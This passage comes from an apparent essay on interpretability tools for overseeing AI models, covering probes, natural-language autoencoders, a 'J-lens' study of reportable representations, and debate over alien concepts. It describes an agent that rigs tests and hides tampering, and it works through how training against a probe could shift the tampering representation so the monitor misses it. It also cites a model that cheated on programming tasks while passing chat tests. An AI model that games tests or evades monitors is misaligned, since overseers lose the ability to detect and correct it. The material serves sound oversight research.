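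Unlike an unrelated instrument, a copy also has the advantage of starting with the concepts of the model it describes. In the audit of Mythos Preview, for example, only the NLA picked up thoughts about graders. An auditor can sensibly use a copy to look for hypotheses and a different kind of tool to test them.

### Training on what a tool reports

Reading a network's activations doesn't change the network, just as looking through a telescope doesn't change a star. Researchers can also repeat the observation exactly, an advantage that Ayonrinde and Jaburi note few other sciences have. Problems arise when a developer uses the readings to train the network, because training does change it.

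Suppose the company penalises the billing agent whenever its activation scores high on d. Training could reduce the penalty by stopping the tampering, or by moving the representation of tampering to another direction, such as g = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is at right angles to d. The activation during tampering might then be

a + g = (1.3, −0.4, 1.4, 0.7)

and its score on d would be

0.65 − 0.20 − 0.70 + 0.35 = 0.10

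This is the same score as the honest repair work gets. The overseer would see the warning disappear while the agent kept rigging tests. Real training might not take this route, but if it did, she could not detect it with a tool that measures d.

Training that doesn't use the tool can also change its readings. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that made it an assistant. They used a message in which a user says they have taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and the pain is gone. Partway through the message, the lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the assistant, but only words like "pain" and "now" in the earlier model. An alarm threshold that suits one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

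The model that learned to cheat on programming tasks shows the risk more directly. Later safety training reduced the number of deception-related words in the lens, and the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved as a programming agent. Someone who saw only the lower count might overestimate the training's effect.

Gurnee and colleagues also used training to deliberately change the contents of the lens. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through 10,000 tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it on reflections based on Anthropic's written principles for its models, but never on how to continue the tasks. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on transcripts where an agent had planted a software bug and the model had to report on the work. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the bug as a real discovery.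 Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the lens. When they removed the directions for 176 words of this kind, the score rose back to 0.22, while the same removal made no difference to the original model.

This is encouraging because the words and the behaviour changed together. A second test measured whether the model would follow hidden instructions to deceive users. On that test, removing such directions also made the original model more deceptive, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the words. After training like this, an overseer who sees "honestly" in a reading knows that somebody taught the model to produce it in such situations. She would have to repeat the removal test to find out whether the word still affects what the model does.

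A developer can still observe a network when using a tool changes it, just as a chemist can allow for a cold thermometer slightly cooling a small sample of hot water. She can keep one tool's output out of training altogether, and plant known misbehaviour after each round of training to see whether the tool still finds it. She can also save a copy of the network beforehand and compare the two versions. But she has to establish again what the tool detects in each new version.

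### Which representations a model can put into words

Most of the paper by Gurnee and colleagues is about the broader question of which internal representations a model can report at all. To answer it, they use the J-lens, which gives every token its own direction at each layer. Usually only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at once. An activation's J-space component is the part that a handful of these directions can rebuild, and it never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

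Gurnee and colleagues compare this component to the global workspace in a theory of the brain, where a small amount of information becomes available to many specialised processes and so can be used in speech and deliberate reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, wrote a commentary for Anthropic, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They mention that their queries influenced Gurnee and colleagues' paper while it was still changing. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

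To find out what the J-space does, the researchers replaced one concept with another and watched the output. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 thought of a sport and then named it. When they replaced the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby. In another, the model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal appeared in the text.

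They then obtained each concept's vector without the lens and split it into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component typically contained 6% to 7% of the variation in the reporting experiment and 10% to 15% in the reasoning experiment. The table shows how often replacing each part had the intended effect.

| Part replaced | New concept among the five likeliest reports | Final answer changed to match |
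|---|---:|---:|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, while holding the J-space fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that even the small effect of the remainder mostly came from its later influence on the J-space.

Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model handled a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in the passage's language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence. It also broke lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the lens. When asked how long the lines were, it correctly answered 46 characters, and numbers did appear. Changing those numbers changed the answer to 65, but a similar change did not affect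 where it broke the lines.

Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position gave a similar result. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but in the strongest version of the test it could answer almost no questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, which supports the idea that models need a written chain of thought for some problems because they cannot hold all the steps internally.

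The 10% figure measures how much activations vary, not how much the variation matters, so it doesn't show that nine tenths of a model's processing lies beyond language. Most of the learned features outside the J-space concern syntax and bookkeeping. Line length is an example of something a model uses without words that people can easily understand, and the model can bring it into the J-space when somebody asks. The lens mainly shows what a model is ready to report at a given moment. What the model could report if asked and what people could understand are separate questions.

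NLAs also suggest that words can convey more than the J-space contains. Their reconstructors recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations from English descriptions alone. The difference between this figure and the J-space figure shows that a property can lie outside the J-space and still leave traces that a paragraph can convey. It doesn't measure the amount of hidden thought, because the two figures come from different models and calculations, and an NLA can score well by describing or copying the surrounding text.

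The worry for oversight is that misbehaviour could become automatic. If training had rewarded the billing agent thousands of times for rigging tests, it might rig them much as it breaks a line of text, without any representation of "cheating" in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough.

The lens has other gaps. It detects single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. An overseer can't tell who is deceiving whom from a list containing "user", "agent" and "deceive". Readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise, either because nothing there can be put into words yet or because the lens can't read what is there. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model.

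Some readings in the later layers also make no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content they have failed to recognise.

### Whether people can learn everything a machine knows

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a network relies on it but people could not understand it even with effort and good explanations. They propose the principle of explanatory optimism, a conjecture that alien concepts are rare or absent. If it is true, they write, "Any Machine Knowledge can become Human Knowledge". The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Both versions assume that people have plenty of time, notes and other aids.

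They take the idea from the physicist David Deutsch and compare it to a fact about computers. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs, given enough time and memory, and perhaps any mind capable of explanation can likewise grasp another's explanations. They offer no argument for this conjecture and invite others to make it precise, then prove or refute it. They do argue that mechanistic interpretability would fail if the weak version were false, which gives researchers a reason to want it to be true but is not evidence for it.

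The strong version is hard to test while nobody has defined the class of complexity. If people failed to understand a network's concept, a defender could always say that the network belonged to a higher class. The weak version needs a way to measure "most", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest the share of variance explained. That measure could mislead, because in the J-lens experiments a tenth of the variance carried most of the multi-step reasoning. People might understand the other nine tenths and still miss most of the reasoning an overseer cares about.

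Humphreys later became more pessimistic. By 2011, Ratti recounts, he was arguing that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". People can stay close to that centre as long as they can translate a machine's procedures and results into their own terms, but Humphreys thought deep networks might not allow this. The computer constructs the details of its own representations and spreads each one over many units, and the representations may refer to aspects of reality "to which humans are not accustomed, and perhaps not even able to interpret".

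The "perhaps" matters because Humphreys, writing with Alvarado, asked whether some of these representations are permanently unknowable but did not claim to have found one. Ratti summarises Humphreys's position as the idea that machines have an "epistemic perspective", a term Humphreys did not use.

Ratti thinks Humphreys exaggerates how much control people lose. In cancer research, biologists can't turn a network's representation into an account of how genes and proteins cause a tumour. But if they only want to sort tumours into types, they can check the network's groups against clinical and laboratory measurements. Similarly, a linear probe that reliably flags tampering is useful to an overseer who doesn't know how the agent came to tamper. The comparison doesn't extend to hidden objectives, because no laboratory measurement can confirm a model's objective.

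Ratti also points out that people choose a network's data, its performance measures and which errors count as serious, so the human perspective is built into the system. This helps an overseer less than it might seem to. Anthropic, for example, controlled the training of Opus 4.6 and still had to search for the cause of its Russian replies. More worryingly, Ratti observes that biologists who use opaque networks may come to value prediction over explanation because the networks offer predictions. Overseers could similarly come to look only for problems their tools can identify.

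A single success or failure would be weak evidence, because people might learn one concept but not others, and a concept they fail to learn might only need a better explanation. The chess study is also a biased sample for this purpose, since it included only concepts that another network had already learned from examples.

A better test would draw features from a network at random, favouring those whose removal changes its behaviour most. People and a second network would both study each feature, using examples and the best available explanations, and then predict how strongly it responds to new cases. A control group would study a different feature. Suppose the second network learned 90 out of 100 features. If people learned 85, that would be good evidence for weak optimism about the first network. If they learned only 30, and longer courses and new kinds of explanation didn't raise the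 number, Humphreys's suspicion would look much stronger, though no such experiment could prove that people could never learn the rest. The unreadable words in the J-lens would suit a first attempt.

The evidence so far is mixed. The grandmasters improved, but there was no control group to show why. In subliminal learning, people can understand how a preference for cats passes through lists of numbers, since a network with two weights is enough to explain it, yet nobody can see the preference in the numbers. This gives optimism a little support if machine knowledge becomes human knowledge once people can explain how it works, but it supports Humphreys if people must also recognise for themselves what the network responds to.

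The two positions also differ in how much time they allow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give people as long as they need, whereas Humphreys defines opacity by what a particular agent can know at a particular moment. A concept that takes ten years to learn would support optimism, but it would not help an overseer who has to decide this week whether to shut down the billing agent.
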